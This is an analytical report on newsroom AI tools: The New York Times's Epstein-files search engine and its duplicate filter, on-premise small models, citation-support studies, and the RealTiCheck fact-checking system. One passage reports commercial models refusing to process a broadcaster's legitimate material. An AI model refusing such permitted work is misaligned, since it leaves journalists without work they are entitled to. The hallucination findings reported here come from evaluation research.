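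At the threshold of 0.92, Diff had a precision of 0.28 and a recall of 0.86, so it caught most of the true duplicates, but most of its flags were wrong. The table compares this threshold with two others the team tried on the same sample. The last two columns are estimates calculated from the published rates.

| Threshold | Pages flagged | Precision | Recall | Flagged pages that were not true duplicates | True duplicates missed |
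|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 82,417 | 0.64 | 0.26 | 30,000 | 150,000 |
| 0.92 (used) | 630,316 | 0.28 | 0.86 | 450,000 | 29,000 |
| 0.80 | 2,682,430 | 0.08 | 1.00 | 2.5 million | almost none |

A sample of 400 leaves a wide margin of error. The 95% confidence interval for precision runs from 0.21 to 0.35, which puts the number of wrongly flagged pages between about 410,000 and 500,000. For recall, the interval runs from 0.69 to 1.00. The annotator couldn't judge 18% of the pairs because the pages were blank or completely blacked out, and the team excluded these pairs from the main figures. If all of them had counted in Diff's favour, precision would have risen to 0.43, and about 360,000 flags would still have been wrong.

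The recall figure also covers less than it seems to, because the team checked only whether each page's nearest match was a duplicate and didn't try to find every duplicate in the collection. They didn't test whether text or images alone would have done better than the two combined.

Nguyen and colleagues point out that many of the wrong flags aren't random. They include differently redacted copies of the same page and forms that someone filled in repeatedly, both of which can help a reporter. This is a fair defence of using Diff to find related pages, but it counts against using Diff to remove them, because it means the filter tends to remove useful pages.

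### What a reporter could miss

The sample query leaves out every flagged page. If the Engine did this routinely, a search could have skipped up to 450,000 pages that weren't true duplicates, or about one page in six. The real number may be lower, because Nguyen and colleagues don't explain which page of a matching pair gets the flag, and the Engine may have kept one of the two. Even then, if the two pages differed, the reporter would miss anything that was only on the flagged one.

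Redactions are the most worrying case. Suppose a reporter searches for a banker who appears in one email, which the government has released twice, once with the banker's name visible and once with it blacked out. If Diff has flagged the copy with the visible name as a duplicate, the query will skip it. The query will also miss the other copy, because the name is no longer in its text. The reporter gets no results, even though the government has published the name.

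Differing copies of the same document were common in these files. Fowler and Diaz found six versions of a Justice Department slideshow about the cases against Epstein and his accomplice Ghislaine Maxwell, each with different information blacked out. A reporter would need all six to see as much of it as possible. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that pairs of differing copies are the most useful near-duplicates and the easiest to miss, because their scores tend to fall close to the threshold.

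Repeated forms are another risk. Reporters asked the Engine to look for financial transactions that nobody had reported, and financial records often come on standard forms that differ only in dates and amounts. A filter that treats two months' statements as duplicates could remove the one unusual payment a reporter was looking for.

The team preferred high recall because in the first weeks they needed to separate new information from an enormous amount of repetition. They adjusted the threshold by hand as reporters commented on the quality of the answers. At 0.97, Diff would have let through more than 120,000 more duplicates, and copies of documents that Congress had released months earlier would have looked new. A reporter who gets the same email 15 times has less time for the other results and may stop reading before reaching the one that matters.

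A filter that catches more duplicates also removes more evidence. The reporter gets a shorter list that doesn't show what the filter removed.

The team's choice seems reasonable for the first few days, when there were more good leads than people to follow them. It is harder to defend when a reporter comes back in May to check whether a particular person is in the files. A safer design would show one page from each group with a note such as "four similar pages" and let the reporter open the others. The tool could also hide only pages that score above 0.97 and group the rest.

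Because the model writes new queries each time, a reporter may be able to ask it to include the flagged pages, but only if they know about the filter and suspect that it removed something. *New York Times folds newsroom AI agents into one tool* (Abu-Fadel, 2026), a trade article drafted with AI and edited by people, describes the filter as a way to find and compare pages with different redactions. Nguyen and colleagues take their examples of such comparisons from the sample they labelled afterwards, so it isn't clear how much the comparisons helped reporters during the investigation.

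### From a lead to a published story

The first version of the Engine ran on one computer. Duy Nguyen, an editor on the AI team, started it on 1 February, two days after the release, and asked people around the newsroom what they wanted to know. Nguyen (2026) recalls in *AI isn’t just a tool. It’s a team sport* that one colleague asked what was new about Woody Allen and another about Noam Chomsky, and that questions about the Clintons and their foundation followed. Nguyen pasted the answers into a shared document, which at times had more than 20 readers at once and by May had reached its limit of a million characters.

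Reporters could use the Engine themselves from 9 February. By mid-June, more than 100 journalists had asked it about 4,500 questions. The team counted roughly 60 targeted reports, most of them about a named person, and at least 20 of these contributed to published articles. In December 2026, Nguyen gave higher but vaguer figures of hundreds of journalists and dozens of stories.

A third of the targeted reports is a high rate for leads from a pile of documents, but it doesn't measure how much each report contributed. Some may have been the whole basis for a story, while others may have supplied one detail that a reporter would have found anyway. Dividing 20 stories by 4,500 questions would understate the tool's usefulness, since a reporter might ask a dozen follow-up questions about one person.

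The stories included Maxwell's role in the Clintons' circle, the financier Leon Black's reliance on Epstein, and the resignation of Goldman Sachs's top lawyer after her ties to Epstein became public. For an article about the British politician Peter Mandelson, a reporter gave the Engine a list of questions, and it answered each one with citations. The Times published the story days later.

Reporters also tried less obvious uses. One asked the Engine to identify the author of an anonymous document, and it found similar writing elsewhere in the files where the author's name was visible. A similarity in style can only be a lead. It might help a reporter decide whom to call, but printing a name because of it would be reckless.

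The team gave reporters three cautions:

1. Don't trust statistical claims.
2. Treat the Engine's reports as fallible.
3. Verify findings against the cited documents, and always add original reporting.

The duplicates alone would justify the first caution. If a reporter wants to know how many emails two people exchanged, a query that includes every page may count one email several times, while a query that leaves out the pages flagged as duplicates may miss separate emails that look alike. Neither count is reliable enough to publish. Reporters also had to complete training in legal standards before they got access, according to Abu-Fadel.

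Most of the verification remained to be done after the Engine delivered its report. The reporter had to open each cited page and read it in context, and even an accurately cited page could contain something false. The Department of Justice warned that the release might include fake images, documents and videos, because it contained everything relevant that the public had sent to the FBI. The files could therefore include forged letters as well as genuine bank records, so reporters could not trust them as they normally would an official release.

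Danis made the same point about a list of tips on Trump that investigators had compiled. "Anyone can call the F.B.I. and give a tip," she said in the article that The Root summarises, and the document alone couldn't show which tips were true. The tips came without names or dates, so the reporters couldn't corroborate them.

Once reporters know an email is genuine, they cross-check what it says. If Epstein writes that he met someone in Paris, a reporter can look for a flight log or another public record that places both of them there, as the Reuters Institute describes. The reporter also has to ask that person for a response, so even one email can take a lot of work before it is fit to publish. George Zornick of the Guardian said that reporters must be very precise about someone's relationship with Epstein and about what remains unknown. Many people in the files had done nothing wrong, and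 a report that lists every mention of a name can make an ordinary acquaintance look sinister.

Most leads failed at this stage. Many concerned living people and unproven allegations, and the Times dropped them. Nguyen and colleagues take this as evidence that the newspaper's verification standard worked. It is some evidence, since a newsroom that trusted the Engine blindly would have published more of the Engine's leads. But without a count of the failed leads and the reasons they failed, nobody outside the Times can tell how many were false, true but impossible to prove, or not newsworthy.

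The Engine can produce a lead in minutes, but a reporter may need days to check it, so unchecked leads pile up. The Times had a large team and a story that was going to run for months, which made it easier to take the time to check them. A smaller newsroom with the same tool would soon have more leads than it could check, and reporters on deadline would be tempted to use the unchecked ones.

### What nobody measured

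The people who built the Engine also reported its success and chose what to measure. That doesn't make their figures wrong, and they are unusually frank about Diff's low precision. But while they measured the duplicate detector carefully, they published no error rate for the reports themselves, such as the share of citations that did not support the sentence they were attached to.

The Times also had no comparison group. It had about two dozen journalists on the files, a list of around 30 names and key questions drawn up in advance, years of earlier reporting, and other search tools, including one that could search images and videos by meaning. Some of the 20 stories might have appeared without the Engine, perhaps a week later. A simple trial could have given half the reporters access two weeks before the rest, though editors competing with other news organisations would not have welcomed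 the delay. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that they ran no controlled study, not even of whether the archive and the headlines improved the results.

The most important gap is that nobody measured how often reporters opened the cited documents. In its Online Journalism Awards entry, *The New York Times's A.I. Toolkit for Investigative Journalism*, the newspaper says its journalists check every quotation and finding against the primary evidence before publication. That is the rule, but they don't always manage to follow it, since the Times published a false quotation from the Canadian politician Pierre Poilievre in 2026.

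The reporters' scepticism may well have been genuine. They asked the Engine whether an irrelevant result meant it was making things up, and whether it was trying to read beneath the black bars, which it wasn't. Nguyen and colleagues argue that citations gave reporters something concrete to inspect and trust. But their scepticism could fade if the Engine is usually right, which is the danger Horn described.

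The Times could fairly easily measure whether reporters check the citations. Its server already records their questions, and it could also record what share of the citation links they open before a story runs. The Times could then see whether that share falls over the months or as a deadline approaches. The measure would be imperfect, because reporters can open a page without reading it and some would find the document another way. A stricter test would be to put a few wrong citations into practice reports and see who notices.

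Better figures would be useful beyond the Epstein story. In late July the Times launched News Agent, an internal tool that combines document search with functions such as searching the archive and drafting public records requests. According to Abu-Fadel, the AI team has also applied its approach to confidential records from Cornell University and to about 155,000 pages of UFO documents from seven countries. The team set the threshold of 0.92 by hand for the Epstein files, which mix emails, scans and court papers. On another collection, the same threshold could hide a much larger or smaller share of the pages, and the only way to find out is to label another sample.

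## Small models on a newsroom's own computers: a test of document search

The Epstein files were already public, so The New York Times could search them with AI without exposing a source. But if a reporter uploads a whistleblower's emails to an AI company, the company has a copy that the newsroom doesn't control. Some newsrooms therefore run a smaller model on their own computers, which keeps the files in-house but usually means more mistakes. *On-Premise AI for the Newsroom* (Hagar, Diakopoulos and Gilbert, 2025) describes such a system, built at Northwestern University and tested on two sets of documents. Nearly all its citations led to real passages, but how often its reports went beyond the documents varied greatly.

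### Why a newsroom may refuse to upload files

*Ask a security trainer*, Freedom of the Press Foundation's advice column for journalists, warns that anyone who doesn't run a model locally is probably using a cloud service that may keep what they upload. It suggests that newsrooms could ban cloud processing of confidential documents but let staff process them on their own devices. Some outlets already have a rule of this kind. The Stanford Daily's *Newsroom Policy on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* forbids the student paper's reporters from sharing confidential source documents with a language model.

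Investigators can go to the outside company instead of the reporter. In November 2025, the US Department of Justice demanded freelance journalist Matthew Cole's phone records from AT&T in a leak investigation, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *NY Times reporter has phone records targeted in ongoing leak investigation*. An AI company that stores a leaked file could receive a similar demand. The reporter's questions might be as revealing as the file, because repeated searches for one official's name show what the story is about. SecureDrop, a system through which sources send documents to newsrooms anonymously, tells sources to avoid chatbots linked to their identity because their prompt histories may be used against them, according to its September 2026 *Warning sources against using AI chatbots*.

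Newsrooms have reasons besides confidentiality to run a model locally. The Norwegian broadcaster NRK had trouble with commercial models refusing to process its material, according to the programme of Dataharvest (2026), a conference for investigative journalists. NRK's projects with models on its own or leased machines included an analysis of 9,000 court verdicts. Leased machines offer weaker protection because someone else owns the hardware. *Journalism escapes the AI subsidy trap* (Grut, 2026) adds that an outside supplier can raise its prices or withdraw a model. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic cut off access to its newest models for some weeks because of a US export-control directive. The local newspaper iTromsø avoids depending on an outside supplier in this way with NicolAI, an investigative assistant that runs on a computer in its newsroom.

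Running a model locally protects only the data that stays on the newsroom's computers. Hagar's guide, *Private, Free, and Powerful*, shows how to add web search to a local model through an outside service. When web search is on, the search terms, including any names in them, leave the computer.

### What the newsroom gives up

A model's size is the number of its parameters, the values it learned in training. Smaller models are less capable and tend to hallucinate more, as Hagar's guide acknowledges, but a computer's memory limits how large a model it can run. At 16 bits per parameter, a model with 14 billion parameters needs 28 gigabytes of memory for the parameters alone, more than most laptops have. Storing each parameter in 4 bits, a form of compression called quantization, cuts this to 7 gigabytes, usually with some loss of quality.

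Hagar and colleagues used it on all three models: Google's Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters, Alibaba's Qwen 3 with 14 billion and OpenAI's GPT-OSS with 20 billion. They ran the models on a MacBook Air with 24 gigabytes of memory, which a small newsroom could afford.

The newsroom also gives up speed. A complete run typically took two to three hours, which is fine overnight but too slow for a story due in 40 minutes.

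### One question through the five stages

One of the test collections was about AI and the environment. Suppose a reporter new to the subject wants a briefing on it. The system works through five stages, and one of the paper's examples, on electronic waste, shows what happens at each:

1. **Synopsis.** The model reads the documents' headers and short snippets, then outlines the main topics and gaps.
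2. **Planning.** From this outline it proposes five to seven separate lines of research, called threads, each with its own aims and search queries. One thread covers the use of AI in managing e-waste.
3. **Search and report.** The model runs the e-waste thread on its own, searches an index of the documents by meaning, and drafts a report with citations and open questions.
4. **Evaluation.** An automated judge scores the report for relevance and coverage. If the score is too low, the system drops it.
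5. **Synthesis.** The model merges the surviving reports into one brief and removes repetition. E-waste now shares a summary with electricity and water use.

The system saves the output of every stage as plain text, so a reporter can see which searches it ran. This is an advantage over a chatbot that shows only its answer. But the later stages work from text the model wrote earlier, so if the synopsis omits a topic, the plan may have no thread for it. The judge in the fourth stage scores relevance and coverage, so a relevant report with a false statement can pass.

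The last stage could also confuse two related subjects. The thread was about using AI to deal with discarded electronics, but the paper's description of the final brief mentions "e-waste concerns", which sounds more like the waste that AI hardware creates. Merging the two carelessly could attach a source about one to a sentence about the other.

Each citation is a short key, such as 7db3cb:0, which the software calculates from the text of a passage. A reporter can use the key to find the exact passage, and software can easily detect an invented key because it matches nothing in the index.

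The paper's sample claim, about a company's accounts, shows why the reporter still has to open the passage. It gives a loss for 2015 of "£1.650k" beside a deficit of "£13,682k". The first figure was probably meant to be £1,650k, or £1.65 million, with a decimal point in place of the comma, but read literally it is £1,650. The reporter can find out which is right, and whether the model or the scan introduced the decimal point, only by checking the source document.

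### How they tested it

The environmental collection held 64 news articles, academic papers and technical reports cited in a Wikipedia article. The other, on Donald Trump's golf course in Aberdeen, Scotland, stood in for an investigation. It held 292 legal filings, building designs, permits and letters from an archive run by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project.

Hagar and colleagues split each thread report into single claims and checked each one. They recorded whether a cited passage supported it and whether the citation matched a real passage. They also graded hallucinated claims as minor, major or critical and combined them into an index:

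severity index = (minor + 2 × major + 3 × critical) / number of reports

A lower score is better. The last column of the table is the share of planned research aims that the model dealt with.

| Model | Collection | Claims supported | Severity index | Invalid citations | Aims dealt with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | AI and environment | 95% | 1.83 | 0% | 100% |
| Gemma 3 | AI and environment | 100% | 8.57 | 10% | 79% |
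| GPT-OSS | AI and environment | 92% | 22.50 | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen 3 | Trump in Scotland | 98% | 1.00 | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS | Trump in Scotland | 100% | 1.50 | 0% | 100% |

Gemma has no second row because it ran out of memory while preparing the synopsis of the 292 golf course documents. That is a small collection for an investigation, so the memory shortage is a serious practical limit.

### Where the errors came from

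Qwen was the most reliable, with the equivalent of one or two minor hallucinations per report. GPT-OSS did almost as well on the golf course documents but very badly on the environmental ones. Its hallucination index of 22.5 there means at least seven or eight hallucinated claims per report if all were critical, and more if some were milder. Hagar and colleagues call Gemma the most problematic model, partly because it often strayed from its plan, but GPT-OSS did much worse on hallucinations.

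They suggest that GPT-OSS drew on its training, since it often referred to documents and facts that its search had not returned. Its training data probably included much more about AI and the environment than about planning permits in Aberdeen. If that explains the difference, the problem should be smaller for newsrooms with obscure leaked files, though a leak about a famous company could bring it back. The explanation is only a guess, because the two collections differ in other ways. Some of what the model added may have been true, but it would still be wrong to write that the documents showed it.

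All of Gemma's claims had support, yet its index implies roughly three to nine hallucinations per report. A likely explanation is that the support rate covers only claims with a citation, while the hallucinations were in sentences without one. A reporter could confirm every citation in such a report and still publish a hallucination, so the sentences without citations need checking first.

The perfect scores for dealing with planned aims are also less impressive than they look, because an aim counted as met even if the model searched, found nothing and recorded that. Both Qwen and GPT-OSS reliably reported empty searches, which is much better than making something up, but the test didn't measure how many relevant documents they missed. In the golf course collection, the searches focused on building plans and permits and missed other material that might have been valuable. Scanning errors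 also sometimes hid passages.

Most of the recorded errors began in the third stage, when the models wrote the thread reports. Nothing later in the system corrected them, so they passed into the final brief, the document a busy editor is most likely to read. The final stage also added errors. Qwen, the best model, introduced two severe hallucinations and an invalid citation while merging its reports on the golf course, the collection on which it had scored best.

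The test was small, with six or seven thread reports per run, and Hagar and colleagues warn that small models' results can vary considerably from one run to the next. The ranking of the three models may not hold for other documents. All three date from 2025. According to Grut, open models now trail the best commercial ones by only months, so a newsroom choosing a model today should get better results if the model fits in its computer's memory.

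### ChatGPT, Gemini and NotebookLM on 300 documents

Larger commercial models also made mistakes when the same group tested them for *Not Wrong, But Untrue*. The researchers collected 300 documents about the attempt to ban TikTok in the United States: 150 news articles, 145 legal documents and 5 academic papers. They wrote five questions, from a broad one about the main arguments for a ban to one that asked for specific testimony with page numbers. They asked the tools each question with 10, 100 and all 300 documents.

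The researchers tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM in July 2025 and ChatGPT, running GPT-5, in August. ChatGPT accepted only 100 documents per project, so it gave 10 answers, while the other two tools gave 15 each. One researcher checked all 40 answers sentence by sentence.

Twelve answers, or 30%, contained at least one hallucination. The rate was 40% for both ChatGPT and Gemini and 13% for NotebookLM, which attaches citations to its answers. The researchers conclude that newsrooms should prefer tools that enforce citations, which is sensible advice, but the evidence for it is thin. NotebookLM hallucinated in 2 of 15 answers and Gemini in 6 of 15. If the two were equally reliable, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about one time in five. The products also differ in ways other than their citations, and those differences could explain the gap.

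Errors came in clusters. A faulty Gemini answer had four hallucinations on average, and a faulty NotebookLM answer had three. A reporter who finds one has reason to distrust the rest of the answer. Asking a narrower question didn't necessarily help. When the researchers asked for a comparison of two named documents, ChatGPT and Gemini hallucinated no matter how many other files they had.

The tools rarely got names or numbers wrong, but more often added interpretations. For example, they described an article as written for a general audience with no basis in the text. ChatGPT presented a possible ban as retaliation for Chinese policy, an idea absent from the document it cited. Several hallucinations did contain invented quotations, which is a serious fault because several outlets published false quotations from AI tools in 2026.

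The most dangerous error for a journalist may be what the researchers call attribution drift, in which a model presents an opinion as fact without saying who held it. One answer turned a senator's view at a hearing into a plain statement about TikTok's dangers. Other answers kept some of the doubt with a phrase such as "is seen as" but left out who held the view. These errors are easy to miss because nearly every word comes from the source. If the original statement accuses a named person, dropping "the senator said" could turn an accurate report into libel.

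### A real citation can still fail to support its sentence

Suppose a senator tells a hearing that a company sells its users' data, and an AI tool writes, "The company sells its users' data", with a link to the right page of the transcript. The citation is valid because the page exists and contains those words, but it shows only that the senator made the accusation.

Software can easily check validity. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) treats whether a source exists as the first question, before whether it supports the claim. A stricter check, which looks for the quoted words in the source, would catch many invented quotations and is well worth having in a newsroom tool. But an exact match shows only where the words came from, as *Evaluating Aviation Safety Knowledge Extraction with SmolLM2* (2026) points out.

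Tests on newer models show how far apart validity and support can be. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, had 14 models research questions on the web and write reports with citations. They checked whether each link worked, whether the page was on the right topic, and whether it supported the facts in the sentence. These are some of their results:

| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the facts |
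|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| OSS-120B, an open model | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

GPT-5.4's links all worked, and nearly all led to pages on the right subject, but fewer than half of the citations supported the facts they were cited for.

When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on searches and other tool uses from 2 to 150, GPT-5.4's support rate fell from 79% to 17% and Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 80% to 58%. The rates for working links and relevance stayed above 92%. A longer report with more references could therefore look more trustworthy than a shorter one but be less reliable.

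The true support rates may be somewhat higher because the test applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, including some it may not have been intended to cover. The researchers also used a language model to judge support, after calibrating it against human review. Searching the open web is harder than searching a few hundred supplied files, so these figures don't apply directly to a newsroom's own collection.

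In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) traced such errors to the step that caused them. One of the three web research systems they examined, TrajectoryKit, runs on the same 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS that did so badly on the environmental collection. In TrajectoryKit's final reports, citations supported only 7.1% of the sentences that needed them. The system often attached an invented, precise statistic to a source that didn't contain it.

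The same model was much better at smaller jobs. It made mistakes in 15% of the sampled sentences when it summarised one web page at a time, 50% in its research notes and 92.5% in its final reports. A language model also judged these sentences, and it agreed with human annotators on only 76% of a small sample from another system, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the rise is too large to dismiss. Hirsch and colleagues attribute the differences between the three systems mainly to model capability. That can't explain a rise within a system that uses one model throughout, which suggests that combining sources is the hard part.

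They also tried a simple remedy on a stronger system, Nvidia's AI-Q. When they gave the model that writes the final report short extracts from the original pages instead of another model's notes, the share of sentences with adequate citations rose from 64.5% to 69.7%. A newsroom with a small local model could go further and leave out the final report. The model would find passages and show them in full, and the reporter would combine them. This would take the reporter longer than reading a finished brief, but it would avoid the step where Qwen introduced its two severe errors. The reporter would also have read the sources before writing.

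## RealTiCheck: checking claims less than a day old

RealTiCheck, developed mainly at the University of California San Diego, searches the web for articles about a claim less than a day old and decides whether they support it. Unlike a leaked archive, the news keeps changing while a reporter searches it, and an hour after a train crash, the document that establishes how many people died may not exist yet. *Designing an Automated Fact-Checking Pipeline for Recent Claims* (Arya, Yenne and Kumar, 2026) tested the system against professional fact-checkers. They usually agreed when it found support for a claim but often disagreed when it found none, in about seven cases out of ten at one setting.

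### Why fresh news is hard to check

The first difficulty is that there is little evidence. *Towards Real-Time Fake News Detection under Evidence Scarcity* (2025) describes a collection of 3,487 recent news items. The researchers hid each item's original source when searching for evidence, to imitate a story that nobody else has confirmed yet, and found no reliable evidence for 37% of the items. Hiding the source raises that figure, but the collection also contains only news that the researchers could reliably label true or false, which probably leaves out the most confused stories.

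The evidence also changes within hours, and early articles often copy a single first report. A search at noon can return a dozen articles that all give the same outdated death toll from nine o'clock.

Searching for news is harder for a language model than reading it. *Web Retrieval Flusters LLMs* summarises a test in which Mirac Suzgun and colleagues at Stanford and Together AI asked six models with web search about the daily news. The models generally answered accurately, especially when the question was in English and contained no false information. Their errors usually came from retrieving unhelpful articles. Fact-checkers' questions may contain false information, because the claims they are checking may be false.

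The choice of search engine also matters. Xie and Ni (2026) point out in *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization* that engines differ in which pages they cover and how soon they add new ones. One engine may therefore return no evidence for a fact when another would return evidence that confirms it.

However, some fresh claims have been checked before, because politicians repeat themselves. Full Fact relies on this when it checks debates live. Its staff compile a document beforehand of claims they have already checked, with verdicts and sources. By polling day in one British election, it was 22,785 words long, according to Full Fact's *Multitasking, AI tools and 22,785 words of preparation*. False pictures also recirculate. In *Manual fact-checking is over*, Caulfield (2026) describes running an AI agent overnight on 82 photos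 circulating on X. Caulfield, who built the agent, calls the results brilliant and says that many of them drew on older fact-checks, in some cases of the same photo.

It therefore makes sense to look first for an earlier fact-check, and in more than one place. Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *Procedure for manual examination of matching claims in disagreement*, started from 11,639 claims that fact-checking organisations had examined, and their software found only 749 that matched, about 6.4%. If nobody has checked the claim before, the newsroom has only today's articles as evidence. Arya and colleagues built RealTiCheck for these claims.

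### From a claim to a verdict

Suppose a post says that a city has closed its main bridge because of cracks. RealTiCheck would handle it roughly like this:

1. The fact-checker types in the claim.
2. The system writes five different search queries. They are meant to bring up evidence against the claim as well as for it, so one might ask whether the bridge is open.
3. It takes the first ten results for each query, which gives at most 50 articles, and fewer if the same article turns up twice.
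4. It can then apply two filters. One removes articles that aren't relevant to the claim, and the other keeps only mainstream news outlets. Fact-checkers can also choose the outlets themselves.
5. It splits the articles into passages, and a language model judges whether each article supports the claim.
6. It calculates the share of articles that support the claim and compares it with a threshold. If the share is high enough, the verdict is "supported". Otherwise it is "not supported".

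*AI szuka dowodów dla dziennikarzy. Jak wypadła w teście?* (2026), an article by the Polish fact-checking site Sprawdzam To, gives the numbers of queries and results. According to pressetext's *KI-Tool "RealTiCheck" überprüft Behauptungen*, RealTiCheck works from information published in the previous 24 hours. If that is a strict limit, the tool would miss a fact-check from last year, and a journalist would have to search for it separately.

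The threshold in the last step can decide the verdict. If eight articles remain after filtering and three of them support the claim, the share is

3 / 8 = 37.5%

The claim passes at a threshold of 25% and fails at 75%. It also fails a majority vote, which needs more than half. Arya and colleagues were surprised that a majority vote often gave worse results than an adjustable threshold. One likely reason is that most articles about an event don't mention every detail. Three reporters may have asked why the bridge closed while five wrote only about the traffic, and a majority vote would count those five against the claim.

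The share also doesn't show why the other five articles don't support the claim. They may not mention the cracks, or they may quote an engineer who denies there are any. The share is 37.5% either way, but a journalist would treat the two cases very differently. Nichols and colleagues warn that unresolved conflicts in the evidence can make RAG systems considerably less accurate. RealTiCheck resolves conflicts by counting articles, which is quick and easy to explain but can't show which side has the better evidence. It would be more useful to show a newsroom how many articles support the claim, how many contradict it and how many don't address it.

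Arya and colleagues suggest a strict threshold for routine work, to avoid false approvals, and a loose one for high-stakes events, to find as many supported claims as possible. A loose threshold may suit an organisation sorting through thousands of posts during an election, but a news desk deciding whether to publish a death toll needs a strict one. A loose threshold would approve more claims just when first reports are least reliable and a mistake would do the most harm.

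### How much the filters helped

Arya and colleagues first tested the system on existing collections of claims with known answers. It achieved a macro-F1 of 0.81, better than comparable earlier systems. F1 combines precision and recall into one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is closer to the lower of precision and recall. With a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.5, for example, F1 is 0.64, while their ordinary average is 0.7. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for "supported" and "not supported", giving both verdicts equal weight even if one is much rarer.

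Weighting the two verdicts equally matters because a useless system can otherwise score well. Suppose 80 of 100 claims have support and a system labels all 100 "supported". For that verdict, its precision is 0.8 and its recall is 1, so its F1 is 0.89. But it never finds an unsupported claim, so its F1 for "not supported" is 0 and its macro-F1 is 0.44.

Arya and colleagues report each filter's improvement in macro-F1 as a percentage. A starting score of 0.68 reproduces all three percentages, so they are evidently relative gains. The last column of the table is calculated on that basis.

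| Articles used | Gain in macro-F1 | Implied macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| All search results | – | 0.68 |
| Mainstream news only | 5.9% | 0.72 |
| Relevant articles only | 14.7% | 0.78 |
| Relevant articles from mainstream news | 19.1% | 0.81 |

Limiting the search to trusted outlets helped, but removing irrelevant articles helped more than twice as much. An article about a different bridge can't support the claim, but the system still counts it, which lowers the share of supporting articles. If four of the five unsupportive articles in the example were about something else, removing them would leave 3 of 4 supporting the claim, or 75%, and the claim would meet the strict threshold too.

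Sources can still matter even though the mainstream filter brought only a small gain. A search engine may already rank well-known outlets near the top, leaving the filter less to remove. Other tools are less selective about sources. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) reports a test of four chat assistants on 100 claims about topics that attract misinformation. Perplexity cited the most credible sources, while GPT-4o cited more unreliable ones on sensitive topics. A newsroom using a tool like GPT-4o would probably gain more from a list of trusted outlets.

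Well-chosen evidence made a large difference in another test. For *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025), Matthew DeVerna and colleagues asked 15 models to predict which of six ratings, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", the American fact-checking site PolitiFact had given to political claims. The test covered more than 6,000 claims from 18 years, according to Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*. The models did poorly even when they could reason at length and search the web, and a curated collection of evidence helped most. But someone has to compile that collection, and nobody has had time to do so for a claim that is an hour old.

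A list of trusted outlets can also exclude the best evidence. Sprawdzam To points out that the proof may already be online in an official statement that none of the chosen outlets has reported. In the bridge example, the city's traffic page might announce the closure 20 minutes before any newspaper does. A newsroom that limits its search to mainstream news should therefore add the websites of the police, the courts, the transport authority and similar bodies.

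The score of 0.81 probably overstates how well the system would do on breaking news. Most test collections use news that is several years old, as *Towards Real-Time Fake News Detection under Evidence Scarcity* notes, and by then the evidence has had time to appear. Arya and colleagues therefore ran a second test on new claims.

### Seven fact-checkers and 174 new claims

Over six days, the researchers paid seven professional fact-checkers to check 174 claims less than 24 hours old, using whatever evidence was available at the time. The researchers compared the fact-checkers' verdicts with RealTiCheck's.

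At the 75% threshold, the fact-checkers agreed with about seven of every eight of the system's "supported" verdicts (a precision of 0.88). At the 25% threshold, its F1 for "supported" was 0.83, rising to 0.87 for claims on which the fact-checkers had agreed with each other from the start.

Two people checked each claim, and they reached different conclusions on 47 of the 174, or 27%. The researchers then asked a third person. Even professionals who check the same sentence within the same day often disagree about whether the evidence supports it, so no system could agree with all of them, and some of RealTiCheck's errors are matters of judgement. The higher score for the other 127 claims is less useful in practice, because a journalist with a new claim doesn't know whether two colleagues would agree about it.

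The university announced that RealTiCheck had agreed with the fact-checkers 87% of the time. Sprawdzam To found no explanation of that figure in the press release and noticed that the closest number in the paper is the F1 of 0.87 for the 127 undisputed claims. F1 is a different measure from percentage agreement, and this score excludes the 47 difficult claims.

The same article reports a result that matters more to a newsroom. At one of the system's settings, the fact-checkers agreed with 84% of its "supported" verdicts but found support for about 70% of the claims it had marked "not supported".

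Every claim was either approved or rejected, so the share of all claims that had support must lie between these two figures, 70% and 84%. A journalist who knew nothing else about a claim in this set could therefore guess that it had support and be right at least 70% of the time. An approval from RealTiCheck raised the chance of support to 84%, and a rejection lowered it only to 70%.

A system that approved every claim without reading anything would have had an F1 for "supported" of between 0.82 and 0.91 on such a set. RealTiCheck's 0.83 at the 25% threshold is near the bottom of that range. The comparison is rough, because the published figures are rounded and it assumes they all cover the same claims. Still, it suggests that the field test's F1 scores are weak evidence that the system can tell supported claims from unsupported ones. The precision of 0.88 at the strict threshold is better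 evidence, since approving everything would have given a precision of at most 0.84.

The verdicts could still help a newsroom decide what to check first. About 30% of the claims marked "not supported" really lacked support, compared with 16% of those marked "supported", so a fact-checker who started with the first group would find unsupported claims almost twice as fast. That fits the purpose Arya describes, to free fact-checkers for harder cases. But the verdicts aren't accurate enough for a newsroom that wants to skip checking the easy cases, because about one in six "supported" verdicts would be wrong.

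The system may find an article that fits the story but supports only part of the claim, and this error is easy to overlook. Sprawdzam To gives the example of a post about how many people attended a protest. The tool finds an article that confirms the protest took place but gives no attendance figure. A journalist who sees "supported" and a link to a respectable newspaper might assume the article includes the number. In breaking news the number is often the part in dispute, so the journalist needs to look for it in the article.

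The test was also narrow. The claims were in English, the sources were American, and the system reads only text, so someone has to check photos and videos separately. The test covered only six days, and a week with an election or an earthquake might have produced quite different results. But the code is public, and the researchers plan to give fact-checkers a finished tool for free, so other newsrooms could repeat the test on their own stories.

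### "Not supported yet" and "false"

Deepak Kumar, one of the researchers, explains that the tool judges only whether the sources contain evidence for a claim, not whether the claim is true. Journalists on a busy news desk can easily mistake "not supported" for a verdict on the claim, when it may only mean that the tool searched too early.

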